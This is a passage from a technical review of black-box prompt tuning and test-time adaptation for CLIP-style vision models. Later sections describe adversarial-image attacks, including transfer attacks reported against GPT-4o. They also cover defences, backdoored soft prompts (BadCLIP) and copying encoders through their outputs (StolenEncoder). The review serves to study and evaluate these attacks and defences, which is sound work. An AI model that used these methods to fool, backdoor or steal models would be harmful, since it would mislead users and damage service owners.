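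The comparison is much weaker as a test of what BlackVIP can do, because BlackVIP had only about 0.4% of its usual training on the paid services. A reader could easily miss this, since the paper and its appendix give the dollar totals for those services but no call budget. Classifying the test images cost $14.60 on GPT-4o and $9.70 on Clarifai, or about $0.0018 and $0.0012 per call. At those rates, the $86.40 and $57.60 spent on training BlackVIP each paid for 48,000 calls, compared with around 10 million calls on LLaVA. At 15 calls per image, 48,000 calls cover the 160 training images 20 times, whereas BlackVIP's normal settings specify 5,000 passes. A full run of 12 million calls would have cost roughly $21,600 on GPT-4o and $14,400 on Clarifai.

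Zhang's team instead blame GPT-4o's low sensitivity to small image changes. In their example, GPT-4o detects noise or texture added to a photograph and still names the flower correctly. But one unchanged label is weak evidence that the underlying scores stayed the same. Results on LLaVA also count against low sensitivity as a general explanation. A frame trained on LLaVA with exact gradients reached 91.3%, so LLaVA does respond strongly to the right frame, yet BlackVIP failed to find a useful overlay even with 10 million calls.

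The way the team obtained probabilities may be part of the problem. Chat models don't return them by default, so the team prompted the model to write a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each class. The model probably rounds these scores, so two slightly different images can get identical scores, which makes the estimated gradient zero. AReS doesn't need to detect small differences, so rounding should affect it little.

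### Could the user do without the closed model?

The local encoder in these tests had already learned from more than a million labelled photographs, so it could be responsible for all of the results, with the service contributing nothing.

On EuroSAT, the objection largely holds for BlackVIP, which reached 73.3% on CLIP after about 12 million calls. Without the service, a linear layer trained on the local encoder with the true labels reached 73.8%. A frame and a linear layer together reached 80.1%.

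AReS does better than the local model alone, and by a similar margin at every training-set size that Zhang and colleagues tried.

| EuroSAT images per class | BlackVIP on CLIP | Local frame and linear layer | AReS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.3% | 59.7% | 66.1% |
| 8 | 71.7% | 68.1% | 73.4% |
| 16 | 73.3% | 80.1% | 85.7% |
| 32 | 72.9% | 86.5% | 91.6% |

The five or six extra points require only one call per image, but they are surprising. CLIP gets fewer than half of the EuroSAT images right, and the primed local model gets only 45.6% before it has a frame, so it is unclear why a layer trained on CLIP's answers should beat one trained on the true labels. CLIP's probabilities do show which classes resemble each other, which may help. Another possibility is that a layer trained on 160 true labels soon fits nearly all of them and leaves the frame few errors to learn from, while a primed layer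 leaves many. Training the layer on softened true labels would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not include that control.

The choice of service matters less than one might expect. The next table lists the 16-shot EuroSAT results by service. The comparison assumes that the team used the same local encoder in every trial.

| Service that primes the local model | Its own zero-shot accuracy | AReS |
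|---|---|---|
| None (local frame and linear layer) | n/a | 80.1% |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 32.6% | 81.9% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 37.5% | 81.8% |
| LLaVA | 40.1% | 73.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 45.2% | 82.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 47.9% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 87.2% |
| Clarifai | n/a | 83.2% |

The three weaker versions of CLIP add about two points and GPT-4o adds seven, but LLaVA subtracts seven, so a LLaVA user would get better results without it. Changing the local encoder has a larger effect. Replacing a ViT-B/16 with a ResNet-50 lowers the average over the four CLIP services from 82.9% to 68.1%.

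Less detailed answers also remove the advantage. When CLIP returned only its top class and that class's probability, AReS scored 80.1%, the same as the local model alone. When CLIP returned only the name of the top class, AReS fell to 70.7%. The program then makes a crude guess at the probabilities, giving the named class one half and dividing the rest evenly among the other classes. Still, on this evidence, a user with labelled images gains nothing from priming on a label-only service.

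For the other nine datasets, the paper gives only the frame-on-local-model column shown earlier, which is a weak baseline. Adding a linear layer trained on the true labels raised that baseline by almost ten points on EuroSAT, and might raise it more on flowers or textures. The gap between 38.2% and 65.4% therefore overstates what the service contributes.

The tests on services with fixed labels also omit the baseline of training a classifier directly on the local encoder. The methods could use every training image in these tests, and anyone with that many labels would try this baseline first. The scores were poor for so much data. With an ImageNet ViT-B/16 as the service and a ViT-B/32 as the local model, BlackVIP averaged 34.8%, the local frame 45.3% and AReS 50.4%. AReS had 6,509 labelled photographs of cars and recognised 4.7% of the test cars.

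One analysis from that setting does show knowledge passing from the service to the local model. On Flowers102, 34.6% of the test photographs were classified correctly by the service with a frame but incorrectly by the local model with a frame. AReS classified slightly more than half of these correctly, or 19.0% of the test set. It misclassified most of the much smaller group that only the local model had recognised.

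On 16-shot ImageNet, AReS reached 80.1% accuracy, against 66.7% for zero-shot CLIP. This is probably the method's least informative result, despite looking like its greatest success, because the local encoder had already learned ImageNet's classes from ImageNet's own labelled photographs. Most of that accuracy was therefore available before any call to the service. Skin lesions were a harder test, since the local encoder had not been trained on them. With a specialised dermatology model as the service, AReS raised accuracy from 62.5% to 63.6%.

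### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation adjusts a classifier while it is in use, using only the unlabelled images it has to classify. The usual reason to do this is that the images now differ from those used in training. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs may be given images affected by fog, motion blur or camera noise.

With no labels, the loss has to come from the predictions themselves. A common choice is their entropy:

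H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Entropy is low when a prediction is confident. The earlier prediction of 95% dog, 5% wolf and 0.03% car has an entropy of 0.19, while three equally likely classes would give 1.10. Lowering entropy often helps because confident predictions tend to be right, but the formula doesn't use the correct labels, so a model can also lower its entropy by predicting "dog" with high confidence for every picture.

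Both outcomes occur on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage. TENT, a white-box method from 2021, lowers the entropy by adjusting a network's normalisation layers. In tests by Zhang and colleagues for the BETA paper, it raised the average accuracy of an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 from 55.5% to 59.6%, but accuracy on the foggy images fell from 65.7% to 2.2%.

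Adapting a model with estimated gradients can lower its accuracy. *SODA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the limited gains of such methods to adaptors that corrupt the features of the images they are supposed to repair. Zhang's team tried three zeroth-order searches for a visual prompt, each using 16 calls per image. Average accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +0.5 points, and on low-contrast images CMA-ES cut accuracy from 32.6% to 4.1%.

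B²TPT (Meng, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *Black-Box Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*) replaces entropy with guessed labels. It takes 32 test images at a time and treats zero-shot CLIP's answers as correct. CMA-ES then searches for vectors to insert into both encoders, in four rounds of 30 candidates, or 120 evaluations per image. In the last round, if the tuned model disagrees with zero-shot CLIP, the more confident answer becomes the label. The method is gray-box because a service would have to accept prompt vectors, although Meng's team call it black-box.

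With ViT-B/16, B²TPT raised average accuracy from 59.1% to 63.7% on ImageNet and four variants, and from 63.6% to 69.9% on ten other datasets. Some of these figures are hard to believe. Its 91.3% on Food101, achieved without labels, is higher than the 87.5% LFA reached with 16 labelled images per class. In the ablation, most of the gain came from fitting prompts to zero-shot CLIP's answers, before the confidence rule was added, yet a prompt that fitted those answers perfectly would only repeat CLIP's mistakes. The later BETA paper lists the same scores, up to rounding, which suggests they were copied rather than replicated.

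### BETA: one frame for two models

BETA (Black-box Efficient Test-time Adaptation) needs one call to the service per image. Its local model, which Zhang and colleagues call the steering model, is normally a ViT-Small with 22 million parameters. BETA learns a frame 16 pixels wide, made up of 39,936 numbers, and gives the framed image to both the service and the steering model.

To check whether a frame tuned on the steering model alone would also suit the service, Zhang's team temporarily opened up the models that stood in for the service and compared gradients. The cosine similarity between the steering model's gradient and the service's was about 0.0006. Two random directions in a space of 39,936 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.005 in magnitude, so the local gradient was no help in deciding which way to move the service's frame.

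BETA instead mixes the two predictions and lowers the entropy of the mixture:

p_H = αp_S + (1 − α)p_B

In this formula p_S belongs to the steering model and p_B to the black-box service, and α is 0.4. Backpropagation runs only through the steering model and treats p_B as a constant. The entropy of the mixture splits into three parts:

H(p_H) = αH(p_S) + (1 − α)H(p_B) + JS(p_S, p_B)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures disagreement between the two predictions and is zero only when they are identical. It equals αKL(p_S‖p_H) + (1 − α)KL(p_B‖p_H), where KL(p‖q) = Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ). Because p_B is held constant, the middle term drops out of the gradient. The remaining terms reward the steering model for being confident and for agreeing with the service.

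Suppose the steering model gives 60% dog and 40% wolf, and the service gives 10% dog and 90% wolf. Weighting them 0.4 and 0.6 gives a mixture of 30% dog and 70% wolf. The mixture's entropy is 0.61, of which 0.27 comes from the steering model, 0.20 from the service and 0.15 from their disagreement (the parts sum to 0.62 because of rounding). The slope of this entropy with respect to the steering model's dog probability is 0.4 × ln(0.7/0.3) = +0.34, so gradient descent moves the steering model towards wolf. Minimising only the steering model's own entropy, which has a slope of ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, would have made it more certain of dog.

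So the service's answer can reverse the direction of the update, which is how the steering model learns from the service. This doesn't explain why the resulting frame should help the service, whose prediction also changes with the frame in ways that BETA can't calculate.

Zhang's team respond with two more similarity measurements. They call the gradient of the mixture's entropy through both networks the ideal gradient. For α between 0.3 and 0.5, it is reasonably similar to both the service's own gradient and the partial gradient that BETA uses. This is weaker support than it seems, because the ideal gradient is the sum of a part that runs through the steering model and a part that runs through the service. If the two parts are perpendicular and equally long, each has a similarity of 0.71 with the sum and 0 with the other.

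The paper also suggests that pixel changes that make an image easier for one network tend to make it easier for others. That may well be true, but the ablations are better evidence than either argument. These figures are all averages on ImageNet-C with ViT-B/16 as the service.

| What the user runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Service alone | 55.5% |
| Mixed predictions, no frame | 54.2% |
| Adapted steering model, averaged with the service | 57.1% |
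| Frame tuned on the steering model only, averaged with the service | 54.7% |
| Frame tuned on the mixture, no safeguards | 51.6% |
| The same with a consistency penalty | 59.7% |
| The same with a filter instead | 60.2% |
| BETA, with both | 62.6% |

The consistency penalty limits how much the frame can change the steering model's prediction. The filter skips images where the steering model is close to guessing and gives more weight to those where the model is confident. BETA also adjusts the steering model's normalisation layers in small steps, much as TENT does. Without these safeguards, the frame does worse than no frame.

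### How far the gains extend

With the larger ViT-L/16 as the service, BETA raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 61.1% to 65.1%. It beat TENT on both services but not the best white-box method, ETA, which reached 65.8% on ViT-B/16 and 67.2% on ViT-L/16. BETA adds only about three milliseconds to a 45-millisecond call. When the 15 kinds of damage followed one another without a reset, it still reached 61.5% on ViT-B/16.

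Zhang and colleagues write that even a fully adapted ViT-Small stays well below the closed services it steers. Their figures support this for ViT-L/16 but not for ViT-B/16. SAR, another white-box method, brought the ViT-Small to 57.4%, two points above the unadapted ViT-B/16. A user could therefore get about a quarter of BETA's gain on ViT-B/16 without calling the service.

BETA's abstract reports a 3.4-point gain for CLIP on ImageNet-C, but this seems to be a mistake, because the paper's ImageNet-C tables cover only the two ViT classifiers. The figure matches CLIP's gain on two other datasets, ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) and ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions), where BETA raised its average accuracy from 60.0% to 63.4%. Several gray-box methods did better on these two datasets, and the best averaged 65.8%.

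BETA raised CLIP's accuracy across five ImageNet collections from 59.1% to 66.5%, slightly more than a method that uses 448 calls per image. The largest gains were on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, and on ordinary ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 66.7% to 77.5%. Ordinary ImageNet has no change of conditions to adapt to, but BETA adds a steering model that, unlike CLIP, learned the 1,000 classes from labelled photographs. The published algorithm also allows the final answer to come from the mixture, so some of this gain may come directly from the supervised classifier's own predictions.

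EuroSAT avoids that problem because BETA built its steering model for that dataset from a small public CLIP and the class names. BETA raised CLIP's accuracy there from 42.0% to 53.3%, but the starting point is low. Other papers get about 48% from the same encoder with a better prompt template and no adaptation, so better wording could account for about half the gain. AReS reached 85.7% with 160 labelled images.

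### A trial on 120 images

The BETA paper's main commercial result is a gain of 5.2 points on Clarifai for $0.40, whereas a zeroth-order search needed more than $100 for a similar gain. At $0.0032 per call, $0.40 pays for about 120 low-contrast images. If the team measured the gain on those images, 5.2 points is about six more correct classifications. An accuracy near 50% measured on 120 images has a standard error of four to five points, so this trial alone is very weak evidence of an improvement.

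The ratio of 250 to 1 also needs careful interpretation. The search uses 16 calls to classify each image instead of one, which accounts for a factor of 16. The rest of the ratio comes from the larger number of images the search needed before it caught up, and that part is uncertain because the trial was small.

The appendix has much better evidence from a larger trial, in which Zhang and colleagues spent $5 on each of the 15 kinds of damage ($75 in all), enough for about 1,560 images of each kind. Clarifai's average accuracy rose from 44.3% to 54.7%. The researchers left out the zeroth-order search because $5 per kind was too little for it.

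## Defending against adversarial images and backdoored prompts

AReS and BETA use an open model to get the gradients that a closed one doesn't provide, and an attacker can do the same. The attacker wants to make an adversarial image, which looks normal to a person but makes CLIP choose the wrong class. Most defences against such images need the model's weights. Whoever supplies a soft prompt can also attack the model by hiding a backdoor in the prompt.

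### How a tiny change misleads CLIP

A visual prompt changes pixels to lower the loss. An adversarial image changes them to raise it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the image, y its correct class, δ the change, and ε the most that any colour value may change. With ε at 1/255, each value can move by at most one level on the 0–255 brightness scale. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping each value's total change within ε. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, is usually harder to resist than PGD.

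Changing each input value by one brightness level is enough for an attack because CLIP's usual input has 150,528 values, and the attacker can move all of them in the direction that raises the loss. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss for value i, changing every value by ε in this way raises the loss by about ε Σ|gᵢ|. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the loss by only ε√(Σgᵢ²). If all the slopes are equally large, the attacker's changes have √150,528, or about 388, times the effect of random ones.

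Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured how random noise and adversarial attacks affect CLIP's accuracy on 16 datasets. Random noise of up to 4/255 left average accuracy practically unchanged, at 61.6% compared with 61.5% without noise. Ten-step PGD attacks cut it to 2.7% with a limit of 1/255 and to 0.1% with a limit of 4/255.

### Attacking a model without its weights

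An attacker who has the weights can compute these slopes exactly. One who sees only scores can estimate them as BlackVIP does, but needs many queries per image. An attacker can also make the image on an open model and send only the finished version to the closed one, which works when the two models share weaknesses.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, made adversarial images with an open model quite unlike CLIP, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. These images lowered the average accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 over eight datasets from 66.8% to 50.3%. Images made with CLIP's own weights lowered it to 13.6%. The transferred images reduced accuracy most on ImageNet, from 66.1% to 28.6%, probably because the ResNet-50 had learned the same classes.

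More recent attacks start from models closer to the target. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found single patterns that can be added to a wide range of images to mislead many CLIP-style encoders and chat models built on them. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used open CLIP models to make adversarial images, and reported success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. An attack succeeded if the chat model described something the attacker had chosen, and it could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 of the full range. OpenAI has since replaced those models, so the figure may not hold for current ones. Still, keeping the weights private is not enough to stop adversarial images.

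### Learning a prompt from adversarial images

Adversarial Prompt Tuning (APT) trains a soft prompt like CoOp's, but on attacked images. Li, Guan and colleagues, in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, introduced it in 2024. It looks for the prompt vectors v with the lowest loss under the worst allowed change:

min over v of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; v) ]

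At each training step, APT makes new adversarial images with a three-step attack on the current prompt, then adjusts the prompt to classify them correctly. Li's team also tried attacking only the fixed prompt "a photo of a {class}". This saves a lot of computation because the same images can be reused throughout training, but it worked much less well.

With 16 images per class and attacks of up to 1/255, APT raised robust accuracy (accuracy on adversarial images) from 32.1% to 49.0% and clean accuracy (accuracy on unchanged images) from 45.2% to 66.5%. These figures are averages over the usual 11 datasets with ViT-B/32. The test attack ran for 100 steps and used the learned prompt itself.

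The starting point of 32.1% is so high because the team used an image encoder that an earlier method, TeCoA, had hardened by fine-tuning it on adversarial images. With hand-written prompts, hardening lowers ViT-B/32's clean accuracy on these datasets from about 60% to 45%, or to 33% if the model has to withstand changes of 4/255. APT gave no effective protection on ordinary CLIP weights, which Li and colleagues consider unsurprising because a prompt contains so few numbers.

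Instead of a soft prompt, one can train a linear layer after the same encoder on adversarial images. With 16 images per class, this layer reached 66.4% clean and 51.0% robust accuracy, about the same as APT. With one image per class, it reached only 30.6% and 21.7%, compared with 51.3% and 35.1% for APT.

Zhang and colleagues' defence, AdvPT, takes less compute. It generates the adversarial images once, stores their embeddings, and trains 32 prompt vectors to classify them, so training needs gradients only through the text encoder. On the ordinary ViT-B/16, AdvPT raised robust accuracy over eight datasets from 13.6% to 37.0% under PGD with a limit of 16/255, and clean accuracy from 66.8% to 77.0%. The extra labelled data doesn't explain the gain in robustness, since a linear classifier trained on clean images scored only 4% to 14% under the same attack.

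The two teams assume different attackers, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict APT's failure on ordinary weights. AdvPT's attacker doesn't know about the learned prompt, and its PGD attack ignores the text and only pushes the image's embedding away from its starting point. This makes the attack weak for its size. At 16/255 it left undefended CLIP with 13.6% accuracy, while Xing's attack at 1/255 left it with 2.7%. Under AutoAttack, which does use the text, undefended CLIP fell to zero and AdvPT scored between 3% and 30%, depending on the dataset and encoder.

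AdvPT doesn't make CLIP less sensitive to transferred images either. The images made on the ResNet-50 lowered AdvPT's score by 17 points, the same drop as for CLIP with hand-written prompts. AdvPT scored nine points higher on these images only because it scored about ten points higher before the attack.

### Robust prompts in ordinary words

Parameter-free prompt tuning (PFPT) searches CLIP's vocabulary for entries that make the model more robust when added to a prompt. In *Parameter-free and Accessible Prompt Learning to Enhance Adversarial Robustness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) typically add 16 entries to "a photo of a {class}". Anyone can then type the resulting prompt into a service that accepts text.

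Finding the words, however, requires gradients, which the search uses twice. It first uses PGD to make adversarial images against the current prompt. Then, for each of the 16 positions, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of word. This gradient estimates how much each vocabulary entry would help, and the search keeps the top L entries. The first-ranked entries from all positions form one candidate, the second-ranked entries another, and so on, giving L candidates out of L¹⁶ possible combinations. The search scores each candidate by its accuracy on the adversarial images and by how little it changes CLIP's predictions on clean ones.

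PFPT needs the weights of both encoders to find a robust prompt, but using that prompt afterward requires only a text input.

With 16 images per class and a limit of 1/255, PFPT raised robust accuracy from 31.9% to 38.0% and clean accuracy from 44.9% to 50.2%. PFPT's reported advantage over APT depends on converting APT's vectors into the nearest vocabulary entries, which removes most of their benefit. Without this conversion, APT is well ahead with 16 images per class. With one image per class, the two are close. PFPT has 49.4% clean and 37.5% robust accuracy, and APT has 51.3% and 35.1%.

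There is little reason to expect these words to protect a closed model. Zhou and colleagues searched on the same kind of hardened encoder as APT, and Li's team found that light methods do little for an ordinary one. The words' benefit may also depend on the encoder, as most of the gain from Liu's templates did. PFPT's words carry over only weakly to other datasets on the same encoder. Words found on ImageNet raised average robust accuracy on ten other datasets from 10.3% to 12.0%, with perturbations limited to 4/255.

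Nobody appears to have found a robust prompt using a model's outputs alone. A user should be able to try by making adversarial images on an open CLIP, sending them to the closed service with many different templates, and keeping the one that classifies the most images correctly. Labels would be enough for this. But the images would stay the same throughout the search, and APT did much worse when its attack wasn't updated as the prompt changed. The choice among sensible wordings also seems to make little difference. In a test by Li's team, four ordinary templates differed by only 0.6 points in robust accuracy.

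### Does a secret prompt protect?

That test also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the prompt. Li and colleagues attacked each of six prompts with images made against each of the six. The attack was strongest when the images had been made against the prompt under attack, except in one case, where the difference was 0.06 points. They conclude that access to the prompt is vital for a strong attack.

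Their own figures suggest otherwise. The table compares an attacker who knows the prompt with one who assumes the standard template, "a photo of a {class}".

| Prompt in use | Robust accuracy if the attacker knows it | If the attacker assumes the standard template |
|---|---|---|
| {class} | 9.97% | 10.47% |
| a photo of a {class} | 10.40% | 10.40% |
| an image of a {class} | 10.42% | 10.47% |
| this is a photo of a {class} | 10.61% | 10.55% |
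| random letters, then {class} | 8.53% | 9.72% |
| random digits, then {class} | 9.40% | 10.16% |

Keeping the prompt secret gains at most 1.2 points here. The largest gain in the experiment, 3.3 points, came when the attacker guessed a string of random letters, which a sensible attacker would not do. Random prompts are the hardest to guess, but they are so much less robust to begin with that a secret random prompt does worse than the standard template does when the attacker knows it.

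A learned prompt is harder for an attacker to guess than a hand-written one, and AdvPT's results suggest that hiding it helps more. But an attacker doesn't need the prompt, since an attack that ignored the text still cut AdvPT's accuracy from 77% to 37%.

Richer class descriptions give similar protection. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures of six kinds of animal so that they would match the template "A photo of a {label}" less well. All of the altered pictures matched that template less well than the originals did. Only 64.8% matched CuPL's language-model descriptions less well, and only 28.6% did so under a method that compares the descriptions with separate crops of the picture. These figures aren't attack success rates, because a lower match doesn't always change CLIP's answer, but they show that many of the attacks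 depended on the wording of one template.

An attacker can remove that dependence by lowering the average similarity to M descriptions at once:

minimise over δ: (1/M) Σ cos(f(x + δ), g(tₘ))

Here f is the image encoder, g is the text encoder, and t₁ to t_M are descriptions of the correct class. A language model writes the descriptions, and a filter keeps the five closest to the class name. The attack weakens any defence that relies on unusual descriptions, but Zhang and colleagues developed it to train a better encoder, not to break APT or PFPT.

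The SAFT encoder reached 35.4% robust accuracy against PGD attacks at 1/255 on 15 datasets it hadn't trained on. The best earlier fine-tuning method reached 31.5%, with slightly lower clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, SAFT's lead shrank to 1.2 points, so its richer descriptions may help less than the PGD results suggest.

### Defending each image as it arrives

Test-time defences adapt to each image, so they need no labelled data for the task. TAPT (test-time adversarial prompt tuning), from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TAPT*, retunes a soft prompt for every image. It starts from a prompt trained on adversarial ImageNet pictures, makes 63 randomly cropped and flipped copies of the new image, and keeps the tenth of the views with the most confident predictions. It then takes one gradient step to lower

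entropy of the averaged prediction + α × D_adv + (1 − α) × D_clean

In TAPT, D_adv and D_clean measure how far the encoder's internal values are from their usual averages and variances on ImageNet, with a robust prompt for D_adv and an ordinary one for D_clean. The default α is 0.5. The best version of TAPT has prompts in both encoders and adds about 0.17 seconds per image.

On the ordinary ViT-B/16, that version averaged about 54% under AutoAttack at 1/255, compared with 17% for the fixed starting prompt and 0.1% for undefended CLIP. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 65.8%, about one percentage point below CLIP's usual score. TAPT resets the prompt after each image, and without resets, robust accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.5%.

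Test-time counterattack changes the image instead of the prompt. Xing and colleagues noticed that a little random noise moves the embedding of an adversarial image less than it moves that of a clean one. They call this "false stability". Their defence first adds random noise n and measures the relative movement:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

If τ is at least 0.2, the image is probably clean and the defence stops. Otherwise, the defence uses the encoder's gradients to push the embedding as far as possible from its current position, changing each pixel by at most 4/255. This doesn't require the correct class, because the current position is probably wrong.

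Averaged over 16 datasets, two steps of this raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 61.5% to 59.8%. Part of the gain came from PCAM, a two-class medical dataset, where robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 52.9%, which is about what guessing would achieve. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell much more than the average, from 59.7% to 49.4%, and the five steps used against stronger attacks lowered it to 34.0%.

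Two simpler defences work on a closed service. The first sends the picture together with flipped and cropped versions, nine in all, and combines the scores. In Xing's tests, this reached 33.3% robust accuracy at 1/255 with no loss of clean accuracy, though results varied a lot between runs. The second rescales each picture at random before sending it. In the AdvPT experiments, rescaling alone raised average robust accuracy from 13.6% to 58.8%, more than AdvPT did. Neither test used an attacker who expected the defence.

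### When the attacker knows the defence

The next table shows whether each attack took the defence into account. The averages cover 11 datasets for APT, PFPT and TAPT, 15 for SAFT, 16 for the counterattack and the crops, and 8 for AdvPT and rescaling. TAPT was tested against AutoAttack and the others against PGD. SAFT's starting figure is for a CLIP model fine-tuned on clean images.

| Defence | Access the defender needs | Attack limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, before and after | Attack aimed at the defence? |
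|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT, 16-shot | weights | 1/255 | 66.5% | 32.1%, 49.0% | yes |
| APT, 16-shot | weights | 4/255 | 51.1% | 10.3%, 20.2% | yes |
| PFPT, 16-shot | weights to find the words, text input to use them | 1/255 | 50.2% | 31.9%, 38.0% | yes |
| PFPT, 16-shot | the same | 4/255 | 37.6% | 10.1%, 13.8% | yes |
| SAFT | weights | 1/255 | 55.3% | 6.6%, 35.4% | yes |
| AdvPT | weights | 16/255 | 77.0% | 13.6%, 37.0% | no |
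| TAPT | weights | 1/255 | 65.8% (ImageNet only) | 0.1%, 53.8% | no |
| Counterattack | image encoder's weights | 1/255 | 59.8% | 2.7%, 39.2% | no |
| Counterattack | image encoder's weights | 4/255 | 56.0% | 0.1%, 20.6% | no |
| Flips and crops | scores | 1/255 | 61.8% | 2.7%, 33.3% | no |
| Flips and crops | scores | 4/255 | 61.8% | 0.1%, 7.8% | no |
| Random rescaling | image input | 16/255 | not reported | 13.6%, 58.8% | no |

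The "no" rows show how well a defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it, and the figures would probably be much lower against one who does. Random rescaling is the clearest example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, years before the AdvPT tests, by averaging gradients over many random rescalings so that the finished image worked at any size. An attacker could handle flips and crops the same way, using an open CLIP model and no access to the service.

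Defences that run an optimisation for each image have a similar history. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested a range of them against attacks designed to defeat them. None was significantly better than an ordinary hardened model, and some were worse. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may also defeat their counterattack.

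On Caltech101, TAPT's best version scored 80.3% under AutoAttack but 79.0% under PGD, which is a warning sign because PGD is normally the weaker attack. The fixed prompt it starts from scored 65.3% under PGD and 57.1% under AutoAttack, as expected. TAPT probably showed the reverse because the attacker made the images before TAPT changed the prompt, so AutoAttack was stronger only against the model with the old prompt. Wang and colleagues also report a "black-box" attack called DI, but they don't name a substitute model. Undefended CLIP scored 7.1% under DI, close to its 4.5% under PGD, so they probably made those images on CLIP itself. The DI result therefore shouldn't be read as evidence about transfer.

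Anyone with access to the weights is safer hardening the encoder and then tuning a prompt or a linear layer, although this lowers accuracy on clean images. Customers of a closed service can't do this and have to rely on its owner. Cropping or rescaling images is still worth doing against careless attackers, as long as nothing important depends on it.

### Prompts with a backdoor

A backdoored classifier works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. It then gives the answer the attacker chose. Bai, Gao and colleagues showed in *BadCLIP* (2024) that a learned prompt can carry such a backdoor while CLIP's own weights stay untouched. (Another paper from the same conference uses the name BadCLIP for an attack on the weights.)

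The attacker in this scenario supplies the prompt, for example by sharing it online as a ready-made adaptation to some task. The attacker optimises the prompt together with a trigger, a faint pattern over the whole image, so that the model classifies clean images correctly but assigns any image with the trigger to a target class. On 11 datasets, clean accuracy was similar to that of prompt-learning methods without a backdoor, so testing a prompt on clean images would not reveal the attack. The trigger worked more than 99% of the time in most cases, and it also worked for classes that weren't in the training data.

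BadCLIP's prompt depends on the image, like CoCoOp's, so a trigger in the image can also change the class embeddings and bring the target class closer to the image embedding. With fixed prompt vectors like CoOp's, a trigger can act only through the image encoder.

Unusually, more access to the model leaves users more exposed to backdoored prompts. These prompts can harm people who run CLIP themselves or use a service that accepts prompt vectors, but customers of the commercial embedding services can't install them.

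### Are readable prompts easier to inspect?

Looking up the vocabulary entries nearest to a soft prompt's vectors is close to useless for detecting a backdoor. Clean prompts already come out as nonsense, as CoOp's mostly did, so a backdoored one wouldn't look any stranger. For Food101, the entries nearest to AdvPT's vectors include "activation" and "pancreatic", and the single vector that APT learned for ImageNet comes out as "pey".

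The words nearest to a learned prompt's vectors also behave differently from the vectors, so someone who inspects the words isn't inspecting the prompt the model uses. In the PFPT comparison, APT's prompt scored 33.2% robust accuracy when converted to words, barely above the 31.9% for a hand-written template. The original vectors scored 49.0% in Li's tests.

Anyone reading a text prompt sees the exact words the model receives. There is also much less room to hide anything, since 16 entries from a vocabulary of 49,152 hold about 250 bits of information, while CoOp's 16 vectors hold about 262,000. A fixed text can't change from one image to the next, which rules out BadCLIP's main mechanism. An attacker could still look for words that make some pattern in the image more effective, and a reader probably wouldn't notice. PFPT's words are meant to help, but Zhou and colleagues concede that they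 don't form a coherent sentence, so nobody could tell from reading such a list whether it protects a classifier or weakens it.

Anyone who has the model's weights can test a soft prompt rather than just read it. If the prompt is fixed, they can compute its class embeddings and check whether one class has moved unusually close to the others, although this won't catch every backdoor. If a network generates a new prompt for each image, there is no single set of embeddings to check. It is safest to train the prompt oneself.

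## Copying a model through its outputs: StolenEncoder and later work

Someone who wants to copy an embedding service starts out just as an honest customer does, by sending it images and storing the embeddings that come back. The customer trains a small classifier on them, as in Linear Feature Alignment. The copier trains a whole new encoder to produce the same embeddings. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, tried this on CLIP and on Clarifai's paid embedding service. (They are not the Liu's team that searched for templates with ChatGPT.)

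### How StolenEncoder works

The copier needs a set D of unlabelled pictures and sends each one to the service once. If f_t is the service's encoder and f_s is the copy, training minimises

(1/|D|) Σ [ ‖f_t(x) − f_s(x)‖ + λ ‖f_t(x) − f_s(A(x))‖ ]

where A(x) is picture x after random flips and colour changes, and λ is 20. The first term pulls the copy's embedding of each picture towards the service's. The second does the same for altered pictures, but uses the service's embedding of the original as the target. The exact target would be the service's embedding of the altered picture, which would cost another query for every picture in every pass. The shortcut works because the usual training methods teach an encoder to give a picture and its altered versions similar embeddings.

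Liu and Jia's team first copied a small encoder that they had trained themselves, then used the copy to recognise German traffic signs. With 2,500 queries, the copy reached 79.2% accuracy, against 80.7% for the original. Also querying altered versions of the pictures took 252,500 queries and gave 79.1%. Training without altered pictures reduced accuracy to 51.5%. An encoder trained on the same 2,500 pictures without querying the service reached 71.4%, so the service's answers added about eight points.

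### Copies of CLIP and Clarifai

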